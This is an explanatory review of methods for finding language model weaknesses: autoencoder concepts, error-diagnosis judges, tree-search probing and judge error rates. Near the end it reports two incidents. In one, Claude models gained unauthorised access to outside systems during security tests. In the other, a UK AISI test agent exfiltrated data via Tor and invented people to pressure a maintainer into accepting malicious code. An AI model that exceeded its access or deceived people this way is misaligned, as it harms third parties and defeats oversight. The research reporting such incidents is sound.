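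Smaller dictionaries are more consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of features matched across five autoencoders with 15 features each. Fifteen categories would be too few for Competency Gaps, whose main advantage is detail.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 to see which features recur. They counted a feature as recurring if another autoencoder had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Many recurred nearly every time, while a smaller group almost never did.

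Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also responded more often to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in the labels of 38.9% of unstable features but only 11.3% of stable ones. Given only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy. If this pattern holds for other models, a reported weakness with "punctuation" deserves less trust than one with a broader theme.

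Individual unstable features rarely recurred from one training run to the next, but together they covered much the same region of the model's internal activity each time. Each autoencoder seems to divide that region differently. This fits Bohacek and colleagues' finding that replacing Llama's autoencoder with Gemma's preserved the themes but not the individual concepts. It also suggests training several autoencoders as a precaution and keeping only the weaknesses that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs to build a more stable autoencoder, which described the model's activity about as accurately as an ordinary one.

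Neurons would avoid the problem because they are part of the model and need no separate training. Two studies in late 2026 strengthened the case for returning to them. Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

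### Labels and absent concepts

A stable feature can still have a misleading label. Llama 3.1 8B cannot process pictures, but one of its worst concepts was "Image contrast adjustments in photo editing and computer vision". The team looked at the underlying text and found that the concept responded to image metadata, tutorials and Photoshop scripts. Other labels are too vague to show a developer what to fix, such as "truth" and "prepositions", two of Qwen's worst concepts on SWE-Bench. Most of Mistral's labels were so fragmentary that the team could list only a few examples.

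A convincing label also doesn't prove that a feature means anything. Méloux and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders can yield plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random settings. Given these problems, users need to read the questions behind each score, which Bohacek and colleagues' web application lets them do.

This method will leave some weaknesses unlabeled. If a model has no internal representation of sarcasm, its autoencoder will have no concept for it, and the model's mistakes on sarcastic text will lower the scores of other active concepts, perhaps "restaurant reviews" or "complaints". The method may therefore be least informative about what a model has failed to learn at all. The autoencoder can also miss a concept that the model does represent, in which case a larger dictionary might recover it.

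### Large closed models

The results come from small, openly available models, and outsiders cannot train an autoencoder on a closed model because they cannot see its internal activity. They could use an open model's autoencoder instead, as the team did when it analysed Llama with Gemma's, because the calculation needs only the questions and the closed model's score on each one. But the categories would then come from the smaller model, and would merge things that only the closed model distinguishes.

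Strong models also make few mistakes on the benchmarks used here. The best model in Vals AI's test of 500 MATH problems got 18 wrong, too few to divide among tens of thousands of concepts. A useful analysis of such a model would need much harder questions or many more of them.

The companies that build large models can look inside them, and by 2024 Anthropic had trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model. These companies would probably need very large dictionaries, since earlier research suggests that the number of concepts should grow with the model's size. They may also have other priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved its main focus from breaking models into understandable components to research that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted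 behaviour.

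## Grouping failures by how the model went wrong, 2026

A model can fail a question about equations because it misreads the question, makes a calculation error or writes a correct result in the wrong format. EvalTree and Competency Gaps would treat all three failures alike, because both sort only the questions. Two methods from 2026 examine the wrong answers. ErrorMap diagnoses answers that a benchmark has already collected, and ProbeLLM writes new questions to find more failures.

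### Diagnosing a wrong answer

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) starts with the answers that a benchmark marked wrong. For each one, a judge model, gpt-oss-120b, receives the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. The other models' answers are most useful when the reference is just a letter or a number, because they show how to reach it.

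The judge first lists what a correct solution needs, such as a formula, a fact or a step of reasoning. It checks the wrong answer against each item and quotes the relevant passage. Then it picks the first major error and gives it a short title in its own words. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues chose the first error because one mistake usually leads to others.

One problem is to find all positive whole numbers a, b and c such that a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The solutions are 10, 10 and 1 in any order. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small Google model, listed all three orders in its working but gave only (1, 10, 10) as its final answer. The judge titled this failure "Incomplete solution set". A breakdown by topic would have counted this as a failure in mathematics, although the model had found every solution.

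Even here, the choice of error is debatable. Before the omission in its final answer, the model had also stopped searching without trying 9 as the largest of the three numbers. This did not affect the result, because no solution has 9 as its largest number. The judge noted both faults, but another judge could reasonably have titled the failure "incomplete search".

### From titles to categories

Because the judge writes its titles freely, a large benchmark produces thousands of them. A language model reads a batch of up to 500 titles, with the number of times each occurs, and proposes at most 25 categories. It revises the categories as it reads more batches, checks the list for overlaps, and then assigns every title to one category. The software can repeat the process inside each category, down to a third level. For example, "Computation Error" contains a group for misapplied formulas, which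 in turn contains a group for geometry.

A developer can build new categories for one benchmark or reuse an existing set. Reusing a set takes less work, because the judge only has to diagnose each answer and assign it to a category. It also makes results comparable.

To create a general set, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues collected the answers of 83 models to 35 datasets, covering subjects such as medicine, mathematics, tables and programming. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, or 7,049 in total. The analysis took about 7,200 requests to the judge and three hours. It produced 17 categories, which they call ErrorAtlas. These are the ten largest:

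| Category | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% |
| Misinterpreted specification | 11.5% |
| Logical reasoning | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% |
| Computation | 8.5% |
| Output format | 7.7% |
| Irrelevant content | 7.1% |
| Factual error | 5.7% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 5.0% |
| Counting | 4.7% |

The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. Elsewhere, the paper gives a list that it says runs from most to least common, and logical reasoning comes first. The percentages also cannot be simple shares of the 7,049 failures, because the paper counts 947 logical reasoning errors in just three of the datasets, and those alone would be 13% of the total. Perhaps the percentages give each dataset equal weight while the list follows the raw counts.

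The order of the error types depends on which datasets are included. Fourteen of the 35 datasets test whether a model can call software functions correctly. On three difficult exam-style benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, logical reasoning accounts for 35% of errors and missing elements for only 8%.

### Answers that leave something out

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues highlight the "missing required element" category. They found these errors in 82 of the 83 models and 31 of the 35 datasets, but they found hardly any earlier research on them outside work on information retrieval. Usually the model answers only part of the question or ignores one of its conditions. The equation with three solutions is one of their examples.

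In a less clear example, a user asked what the drug Tasmar contains. GPT-4o correctly named the active ingredient, tolcapone, and explained what the drug is for. The reference answer also listed 13 inactive ingredients, so the judge titled the failure "Omission of Required Ingredient List". The omission would matter to someone avoiding lactose, which is on the list, but not to someone who only wanted to know what kind of drug it is. Some failures in this category may therefore reflect how much detail the reference answers include.

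The category also mixes different problems. Its subcategories include empty outputs and failures to repeat the prompt when told to, which probably have different causes from a forgotten solution. One of the smaller categories, "Inappropriate Refusal", is supposed to cover models that refuse acceptable requests, but one of its subcategories is for models that fail to refuse forbidden ones.

### Choosing a model or a repair

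Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that about 44% of errors on the three exam-style benchmarks have little to do with reasoning, although the benchmarks are known for testing it. But half of that 44% are computation errors, and many people would count calculating correctly as part of the skill tested by Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark.

The breakdown is more useful for comparing models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.8% higher on average than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of general benchmarks, and much of the difference came from fewer computation errors and gaps in reasoning. Paying more for Pro might therefore make sense for a company that needs calculations, but not for one that mainly needs text. On MMLU-Pro, a larger share of GPT-4o's errors were failures of reasoning, while Gemini 1.5 Pro made more factual errors. All these models are from 2024, so the method matters more here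 than the results.

Knowing the type of error can also help a developer choose a fix. Arbuzov and colleagues give the example of constrained decoding, in which software blocks any next piece of text that would break a required format. This rules out format errors and can force a model to fill in every required field, but it does not make the contents correct. They also cite a debugging study in which showing the model the result of running the program helped with syntax and reference errors but not with logic errors. A developer who saw only a label such as "Python questions" would not know which of these problems the model has.

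### How reliable are the diagnoses?

To check the diagnoses, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues gave them to a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 91.1%. To check the categories, they showed the same model each error with its assigned category and a random other category, and it picked the assigned one 92% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and a random alternative is often obviously wrong. Neither check used human reviewers, so both could miss mistakes that the two models share.

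The results were less reassuring when the team reworded the judge's instructions and repeated the diagnosis. The team compared 100 of the new titles with the originals by hand. In 75 cases, the two titles expressed the same idea in different words or at different levels of detail. In the other 25, they named different errors. Both titles could be right, since some of those answers may contain several errors, but a developer who acted on only one title might fix the wrong thing.

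One published diagnosis is clearly incomplete. The model answered that nine particular planes divide space into 166 regions, when the correct number was 48. The judge attributed the error to a formula that assumes the planes are in general position, with no special alignment. But that formula gives 130 for nine planes, so the wrong assumption cannot explain the answer on its own, and the judge seems to have missed a second error.

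The overall categories are more stable than the individual titles. When the team repeated the process with a 15% sample and reworded instructions, 88% of the original categories reappeared. With a 5% sample and a smaller model, only 52% did, including eight of the ten most common. Because both the sample size and the model changed, it is unclear which caused the drop.

The team also compared ErrorMap's results with a manual analysis of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, which attributed 39% to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge, 12% to calculation and 4% to misunderstanding the question. The other 10% fell outside these categories. ErrorMap produced a similar distribution. This is the best evidence that its totals are meaningful, but two analyses can agree on the totals and still disagree about individual answers.

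### How ProbeLLM chooses its next question

ErrorMap can diagnose only failures that someone has already collected. ProbeLLM, which Huang and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, both diagnoses failures and searches for new ones.

The search starts from benchmark questions that the target model failed. GPT-5.2 then writes new questions, either on a new topic or as variations on an earlier question. For a new topic, the software clusters the questions asked so far, takes a typical one from each cluster, and tells GPT-5.2 to write about something different from all of them. For a variation, GPT-5.2 keeps the topic and changes details such as names or quantities.

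Each new question becomes a branch of the question it came from, so the search grows two trees, one for new topics and one for variations. The software decides where to grow them with a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which programs for playing board games also use. For each option v, it counts the new questions that the search has already tried there, N(v), and how many of those the target model failed, E(v). The option's score is

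E(v)/N(v) + β × √(ln N / N(v)),

where N is the number of questions tried across all the options at that point. The first term favours options that have produced many failures, and the second favours options that the search has hardly tried. The constant β sets the balance between them.

Suppose the software is testing the hotel chain's booking assistant and β is 1. It has tried 20 variations on earlier questions, of which the assistant failed 8, and 10 questions on new topics, of which it failed 3. The scores are

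variations: 8/20 + √(ln 30 / 20) = 0.40 + 0.41 = 0.81

new topics: 3/10 + √(ln 30 / 10) = 0.30 + 0.58 = 0.88.

The software therefore tries a new topic, even though the assistant has failed more often on variations. If the assistant passes the next two questions on new topics, the score for new topics falls to 0.79 while the score for variations rises to 0.82, and the software switches back to variations. It uses the same formula to choose which earlier question in the chosen tree to build on.

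Huang and colleagues also calculate the chance that variations will confirm a failure. If each variation has at least a probability p of failing, the chance that n independent variations produce at least one more failure is at least

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of five variations has a 30% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 83%. The calculation assumes that failures cluster among similar questions. Even if they do, a second failure is weak evidence that both failures have the same cause.

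### Checking the answers with tools

GPT-5.2 can run Python code and search the web, both to write a question and to establish its answer. For example, it can compute a sum exactly. If its code still fails after three retries, the software discards the question. GPT-5.2 grades the target model by comparing its response with the reference answer. ProbeLLM therefore only works for questions with a definite answer, and cannot yet test how well a model writes essays or gives advice.

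Five people reviewed a sample of the questions. They judged 93.6% of the questions answerable and 96.4% unambiguous, and 93.6% of the reference answers correct. They agreed with all of GPT-5.2's verdicts in the sample. Strong models fail fewer tests, so errors in the reference answers can make up a larger share of their apparent failures. GPT-5.2 itself failed 29% of its tests, so if 6.4% of all reference answers are wrong, they could account for up to about a fifth of its apparent failures.

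Each test cost less than $0.10 in computing. Huang and colleagues ran 100 tests on each of five benchmarks, so testing one model cost less than $50.

### Marking where a failure mode stops

ProbeLLM embeds each failed question together with a description of the mistake, then uses a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN to find dense groups of failures. HDBSCAN labels isolated failures as noise, whereas the K-means algorithm in EvalTree assigns every item to a group.

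A language model then describes what the failures in each cluster have in common. The software gives it three typical failures from the centre of the cluster and some from the edge. It pairs each failure with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly, because a description based only on failures might be too broad.

Suppose one cluster contains the booking assistant's wrong check-out dates, and most of them involve stays that run from February into March. Given only the failures, the language model might describe the problem as stays that cross the end of a month. But the assistant gives the right date for a five-night stay from 27 February 2027 and the wrong date for the same stay in 2028. Comparing the two narrows the description to stays that run from February into March in a leap year.

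These comparisons improve on a plain list of failures because they also show a developer what the model can do. But for clusters below a set size, the software gives the language model all the failures and no successful answers. The nearest success may also differ from the failure in several ways, which would leave the cause unclear.

The five reviewers rated the resulting descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy, detail and usefulness. In another test, they saw four failures from one cluster and one from a different cluster, and picked out the odd one 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But they may often have recognised it by its subject, so this does not prove that the other four shared a mistake.

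### More clusters than the benchmarks reveal

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models. Their discovery rates ranged from 31% for gpt-oss-20b on questions based on SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B on Python problems. For four of the models, the team also clustered the failures on the original benchmarks:

| Model | Clusters from benchmarks | Average size | Clusters from ProbeLLM | Average size |
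|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30.3 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60.3 | 19 | 12.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114.0 | 11 | 13.6 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25.0 | 18 | 10.6 |

More failures alone cannot explain the difference. For Llama, the clusters contain about 240 failures in both cases, but ProbeLLM's failures form 19 clusters and the benchmarks' form 4. When the team mixed equal numbers of failures from the two sources and clustered them together, few clusters contained both kinds.

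However, the search itself probably creates some of these clusters. Variations on one question form a tight group, and the instruction to find new topics keeps such groups apart. A cluster may therefore be a set of similar questions rather than a distinct way of going wrong. For example, one of GPT-5.2's clusters is defined by its subject, hyperfine splitting in spectroscopy, and not by a type of failure.

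The number of clusters also depends on which model writes the questions. In a comparison of OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 had 16 clusters and GPT-5.2 had 5, which Huang and colleagues interpret as progress. But GPT-5.2 had 10 clusters when either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 70B wrote the questions. GPT-5.2 failed on 46% of Llama's questions and 32% of Claude's. Llama's questions may have been harder, or Llama may have written more incorrect reference answers. The paper doesn't break down its human checks by question writer, so they don't show which explanation is right.

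The clusters also depend on the HDBSCAN settings. Huang and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings and looked at pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one. On average, these pairs shared a cluster under 55% to 82% of the combinations, depending on the model. They consider this stable, but at the lower end many pairs separate when the settings change.

### What "noise" measures

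On Llama 3.1 8B, 37% of the failures ProbeLLM found did not fit into any cluster, compared with 61% for AutoDetect, the 2024 method that has GPT-4 write an exam, and 77% for PAIR. Huang and colleagues ran the two older methods only on this small model. Across all the target models, ProbeLLM's figure ranged from 32% to 51%.

The team also shortened the older methods. Its version of AutoDetect ran for at most three rounds and wrote three questions per topic, while the original had ten further turns after its opening questions. PAIR is designed to get around a model's safeguards, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a point of reference. ProbeLLM also has a built-in advantage, because its variations give many failures a close neighbour.

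A noisy failure, meaning one that fits no group, may still be a real error that the search never followed up. Low noise makes a report easier to read because the failures form neat groups, but someone looking for rare problems should also read the failures outside them.

### Failures with many steps

A judge can read an exam answer in full, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps, such as running commands and calling other programs. The record of these steps is called a trace. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that leading reasoning models were generally less than 10% accurate at identifying the agent or step that caused a failure in a system of several agents.

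Such failures often involve more than one fault. IBM Research and UC Berkeley's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* describes applying an existing list of failure types to 310 traces of models handling computer operations. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 2.6 types of failure per trace. ErrorMap records only the first major error, so it would miss more than half of them.

Scale Labs divides the work among several agents. One reads small samples of traces and proposes patterns, which the system then validates. The agents use 14 purpose-built tools to search and split the traces instead of reading them all at once.

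A model may also fail because the test is faulty. *Verifying the Verifiers* separates failures caused by a coding agent from those caused by unclear instructions, unreliable tests or broken software environments. Human annotators agreed closely on this distinction in 158 cases, scoring above 0.84 out of 1 after correction for chance. ErrorAtlas has no category for a faulty question, although ErrorMap's judge can leave the diagnosis blank if it finds no error in the answer.

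### How many failure modes remain unseen?

If 7,049 failures produced 17 categories, a developer may want to know how many more failures it would take to find another five. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that within one area of use, the number of modes found after T failures is at most

A + σ ln T,

up to a ceiling set by that area. A and σ are constants. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, each new mode requires multiplying the number of failures. If the true count stays close to this limit, finding q more modes takes e^(q/σ) times as many failures.

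With the planning value of σ = 1.85, finding five more failure modes requires about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more requires about 220 times as many. At that rate, ErrorAtlas would need roughly 105,000 failures instead of 7,049 to go from 17 to 22 categories.

This logarithmic rule is an assumption, and nobody has measured the curve. Arbuzov and colleagues calibrated the rule on three published sets of error categories, using only the final number of categories in each. That gives one point per set, which is not enough to determine the shape of a curve. With A set to zero, they got values of σ from 0.87 to 1.85. At 0.87, finding five more failure modes would require over 300 times as many failures.

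The paper also mentions a rival rule, Heaps' law, which describes how the number of different words grows as a text gets longer. If failure modes followed it, going from 17 modes to 22 would require less than twice as many failures. There isn't enough evidence to choose between the two rules, so the factor of 15 is best treated as an illustration.

The number of categories is partly a choice. ErrorMap's software allows no more than 25 at each level and merges those that overlap. Another calibration set comes from HumanEval, where two types of error message cover 86% of failures. The more general one, AssertionError, means only that a program failed a check, usually because it returned a wrong result, which many different mistakes can cause. A list of labels this broad can seem complete even when most of the underlying causes are unknown.

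A developer could measure the curve by taking larger and larger random samples of failures, sorting each sample into categories from scratch, and counting the categories. Arbuzov and colleagues say that nobody has published such a curve for language model errors. They argue that no finite list can cover every possible use, but that a product with fixed tasks, users and rules may have a limited number of recurring failures, so the curve would be most useful for a single product. The hotel chain could plot the curve for its booking assistant from its own records, but would have to start again if the assistant also began booking flights.

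Rare modes also matter less to the overall failure rate. With 17 categories, Arbuzov and colleagues' approximation puts 57% of errors in the five largest and 81% in the ten largest. The corresponding totals in ErrorAtlas are close, at 54% and 84%. A developer who wants fewer errors overall should therefore start with the common categories. A rare error can still be important if it could do serious harm, such as deleting the wrong files.

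## What people and automated methods each find, miss and get wrong

Automated methods can test a model thousands of times for what a few days of human work would cost. Whether that is worth the money depends on how many of the reported failures are real and which failures the search misses.

### The price of a test

Huang and colleagues calculate that one test in ProbeLLM costs about five to ten cents, depending on the benchmark and on whether GPT-5.2 writes a variation or looks for a new topic. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers earned $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation, roughly 15 to 40 times as much. The comparison is inexact because a crowdworker held a whole conversation and also rated the result. Users run into some failures themselves, at no cost to the developer.

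These figures exclude the time people spend confirming that reported failures are real. For a strong model, this checking can cost more than running the tests.

### Checking the tests and the judges

The teams behind AutoDetect, Automated Capability Discovery and ProbeLLM all asked people to check a sample of their tests:

| Method | Reviewers | Acceptable tests | Correct reference answers | Agreement with the judge model |
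|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 3 annotators | 98.0% reasonable | 87.3% | 88.7% |
| Automated Capability Discovery | Crowdworkers | 92.2% clear and valid | – | F1 of 0.86 |
| ProbeLLM | 5 computer science students | 93.6% answerable, 96.4% unambiguous | 93.6% | 100% |

AutoDetect's reviewers saw only 150 items, 50 from each subject. From sampling error alone, the true share of correct reference answers could be anywhere from about 81% to 92%. The three reviewers also agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.44 and 0.49 out of 1 after correction for chance.

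The agreement figure of 88.7% doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes. If a model answered 90% of questions well, a judge that approved every answer would agree with people 90% of the time and find no failures. Such mistakes matter less when ranking models, because a judge that is wrong about equally often for every model can still put them in the right order. Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between AutoDetect's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote.

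In Automated Capability Discovery, the judge was more likely to pass an answer that people rejected than to reject one that they passed, so a developer who relies on it will miss some failures. Its F1 score of 0.86 may also be misleading, because Lu and colleagues seem to count a pass as the positive result. If so, a judge that passed every answer would get the same score when people accepted 75% of them. The judge and the crowdworkers agreed less often on tasks that the crowdworkers rated very difficult, but the crowdworkers may have been the ones who were wrong on those tasks.

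ProbeLLM has the best figures for its judge, but Huang and colleagues do not report how many items the students reviewed. The students saw the evidence for each reference answer before judging the answer. They needed this help with specialist questions, but it may also have made them more likely to accept the answer. They rated ProbeLLM's questions above those of the competing methods, which Huang and colleagues attribute to ProbeLLM's use of web searches and Python.

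### Two doubtful examples

Anyone can check the examples that a team chooses to publish. Lu and colleagues describe one GPT-4o failure as puzzling. GPT-4o had to reverse the order of the words in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog.", capitalise each one, and then replace "dog" with "cat". Its answer began with "Dog." and did not include "cat". But capitalising the words leaves no lower-case "dog" to replace, so a program that followed the instructions literally would produce exactly the same output. Most people would still expect "Cat.", so the answer is arguably a failure, but it is weak evidence that the model can't follow simple instructions.

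They also give an example of surprisingly good spatial reasoning, in which GPT-4o had to identify a solid from three views. Read literally, the front view shows a 4-unit square under a 3-unit triangle, for a total height of 7 units, but the side view is only 5 units tall. GPT-4o described a square pyramid 3 units high, then gave the whole object a height of 5. The question is unclear, and the answer leaves 2 units unexplained.

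### Why a better model needs a better judge

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers. Here is what it does with 1,000 tests of a weaker model and 1,000 of a stronger one:

| | Model fails 20% of tests | Model fails 2% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 200 | 20 |
| Real failures flagged | 180 | 18 |
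| Good answers flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Total flagged | 260 | 116 |
| Spurious share of flags | 31% | 84% |

In general, if the model fails a share p of the tests and the judge catches a share s of failures and flags a share f of good answers, then

spurious share = f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + sp].

The judge is equally good in both columns, but its reports are less useful for the stronger model because that model produces fewer failures to catch and more good answers that the judge can flag by mistake.

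The judge also hides much of the improvement. The real failure rate falls to a tenth of what it was, but the flagged share falls only from 26% to 11.6%. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this by calculating

p = (flagged share − f) ÷ (s − f) = (0.116 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.02.

However, when failures are rare, a small error in f, the share of good answers the judge flags, changes the corrected estimate a lot. If the tester assumes f is 10% but it is really 9%, the estimate comes out at 0.8% instead of 2%. If f is really 11%, the estimate comes out at 3.2%. A sample of 150 items is too small to measure f that precisely.

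Questions written by people can cause the same problem. In their audit for *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues removed nearly half of the question groups that people could solve but at least one model had failed. A good model will usually "fail" a question with a wrong reference answer, so a search for failures collects faulty questions along with hard ones. The removal rate therefore doesn't show how much of everything the team wrote was faulty.

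### Reducing false alarms

A program can check some answers exactly. In Automated Capability Discovery, the scientist model writes a scoring program for tasks with a single right answer, and GPT-4o judges only the open-ended ones. If a check flagged 1% of good answers instead of 10%, the share of flagged failures that are spurious would fall from 84% to 35% for the stronger model. But a program that looks for an exact match may reject a correct answer because of a full stop.

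Another remedy is to count a failure only when two judges flag it. If each has the error rates above and they make their mistakes independently, both will flag about 16 of the stronger model's 20 failures and 10 of its 980 good answers, so only 38% of the shared flags are false. But two language models may well make the same mistakes, particularly if both receive the same wrong reference answer. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 75% of the shared flags are still false.

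People can also review the flagged answers. At five minutes each, the 116 flags for the stronger model take nearly ten hours to review and yield 18 real failures, or 32 minutes per failure, compared with about 7 minutes for the weaker model. This review misses the stronger model's two failures that the judge passed, which are among the 884 unflagged answers. Someone who read 100 of those at random would have about a 21% chance of seeing at least one.

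### Comparing what each side finds

A fair comparison of coverage would give people and an automated search the same target model, budget and standard of success. The best-known comparisons do not do this. The user studies of CheckList and AdaTest compared people who had different tools. Perez and colleagues' automated search made about a hundred times as many attempts as the human testers, and Anthropic's 2026 audit included only three saboteur models.

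Bohacek and colleagues compared automated methods with one another. Each method has its own list of weaknesses, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro match the categories of garak and AutoDetect to the concepts in their own method, Competency Gaps. Then they counted how many of the other methods' findings it had recovered:

| Other method | Target model | Categories compared | Flagged by the other method | Of these, also flagged by Competency Gaps | Flagged only by Competency Gaps |
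|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| garak | Gemma 2 2B | 11 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| AutoDetect | Llama 3.1 8B | 116 | 43 | 42 | 73 |
| AutoDetect | Gemma 2 2B | 116 | 43 | 43 | 73 |

The last two columns together show that Competency Gaps flagged 115 of AutoDetect's 116 categories for Llama and all 116 for Gemma. Bohacek and colleagues present the near-perfect recovery as a success and the last column as extra weaknesses that the other methods missed. But a method that flags everything will recover any list of weaknesses, so the comparison doesn't show that Competency Gaps can distinguish weak areas from strong ones.

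The rule for flagging a category probably explains this. One low-scoring concept appears to be enough, since the flagged categories also contain concepts on which the model did well. At least 62% of Gemma's labelled concepts count as gaps, so five concepts drawn at random would include at least one gap 99% of the time. For Llama, where the share is at least 18%, twenty concepts would include at least one gap 98% of the time. Gemini could assign many more than twenty concepts to a single category, and in a related comparison it assigned at least 70.

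That related comparison was with Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a language model checks each prompt in a benchmark for seven qualities. On Vectara, a test of factual accuracy in summaries, the model labeled 99% of the prompts as requiring problem-solving and 1% as requiring creativity. In Competency Gaps, by contrast, the concepts matched to creativity had the highest average coverage of the seven groups, and those matched to problem-solving had the lowest. Both results could be right, because a prompt can mention creative work without requiring any, so neither result can be used to check the other.

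Bohacek and colleagues also ran EvalTree on MATH. Across a range of thresholds, it produced 71 weakness profiles for Llama, which answered 42.7% of the questions correctly, but only 4 for Gemma, which answered 5.3%. EvalTree reports the broadest group of questions that qualifies as weak, and for a model that fails almost everything, that group is probably close to the whole benchmark. The length of a list of weaknesses is therefore a poor measure of how weak a model is.

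For both Llama and Qwen3-4B, the first weakness EvalTree reported was a broad skill involving functions, sequences and series. Both models may lack that skill, or those questions may be hard for most models. For the DeepSeek-trained Llama, EvalTree reported polynomial roots and matrices, while Competency Gaps reported boxed answers, long numbers and C# code. Bohacek and colleagues call the two views complementary, but they did not test which better predicts the model's failures on new questions. Some of the differences may therefore be errors by one method or the other.

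### Estimating what two searches missed

Testers can apply capture-recapture to failure modes. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch some, mark them and let them go. Later they catch a second group and see how many carry a mark.

Suppose one search finds 12 failure modes and another finds 10, of which 6 are on both lists. The first search found 6 of the second's 10, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the modes that exist, there are 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. In general,

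estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both.

The two searches have found 16 different modes, so about four remain. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the searches had shared five modes, the estimated total would be 24 instead of 20, and if they had shared seven, it would be 17. Someone also has to decide when two descriptions refer to the same mode, and a single decision could change the estimate by that much.

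The calculation assumes that a failure mode found by one search is no more likely to be found by the other. This is doubtful if both searches use the same language model to write questions. Suppose the target model has 40 failure modes, and 20 of them involve pictures, which neither search uses. The searches could find 12 and 10 of the others, with 6 in common, and the estimate would still be 20. The estimate is too low when both searches miss the same kinds of failure. Searches that deliberately look in different places make it too high, because they share few findings even when few modes remain to be found.

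Automated Capability Discovery gives some idea of how this could happen. Lu and colleagues repeated their search with different random starting points and got a consistent collection of tasks each time. Two such runs would share many findings, so capture-recapture would suggest that little remained to be found. But about 20% of GPT-4o's proposals still counted as new after 5,000 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed kinds of task that GPT-4o had not. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several models to write the tests. A human tester would probably be even better for the second search, since a person is less likely than another model to share the first model's blind spots.

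The formula also fails when a method flags nearly everything. For the Llama results from AutoDetect and Competency Gaps, it would give 43 × 115 ÷ 42, or about 118 weak categories, when there are only 116 categories in total.

### Records that nobody thought to search

Automated methods can read far more than people can, but someone has to choose the material. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company had found them by having AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model might have had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search left out a set of transcripts that should have been included. Staff came across the set in August while collecting material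 for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident in it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A person would need around 4,000 working years to read them at one minute each. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

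Finding all four incidents again is a useful but small check. False alarms are also a much bigger problem in a search for four incidents among millions of records than in ordinary testing. If the second stage had wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in 1,000, people would have had to sort through about 9,200 false alarms.

### A failure that no test was looking for

Automated searches can find failures that are new to the model running the search. When GPT-4o wrote tests for Llama 3 8B, it found a logic puzzle that made the smaller model repeat the same few clauses until it ran out of space. Lu and colleagues count such failures as discoveries for GPT-4o because its training data ended before Llama 3 was released. They add that researchers already knew small models could fail in this way.

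A more surprising discovery came from a test with another purpose. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure models' hacking skills. Each AI agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data. On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and they stopped every run within an hour.

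UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so the conditions differed from ordinary use.

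The score on such a challenge shows only whether an agent retrieved the data, so thousands more scores would not have shown whom it tried to deceive along the way. General security monitoring raised the alert, and people then recognised what the agent was doing.

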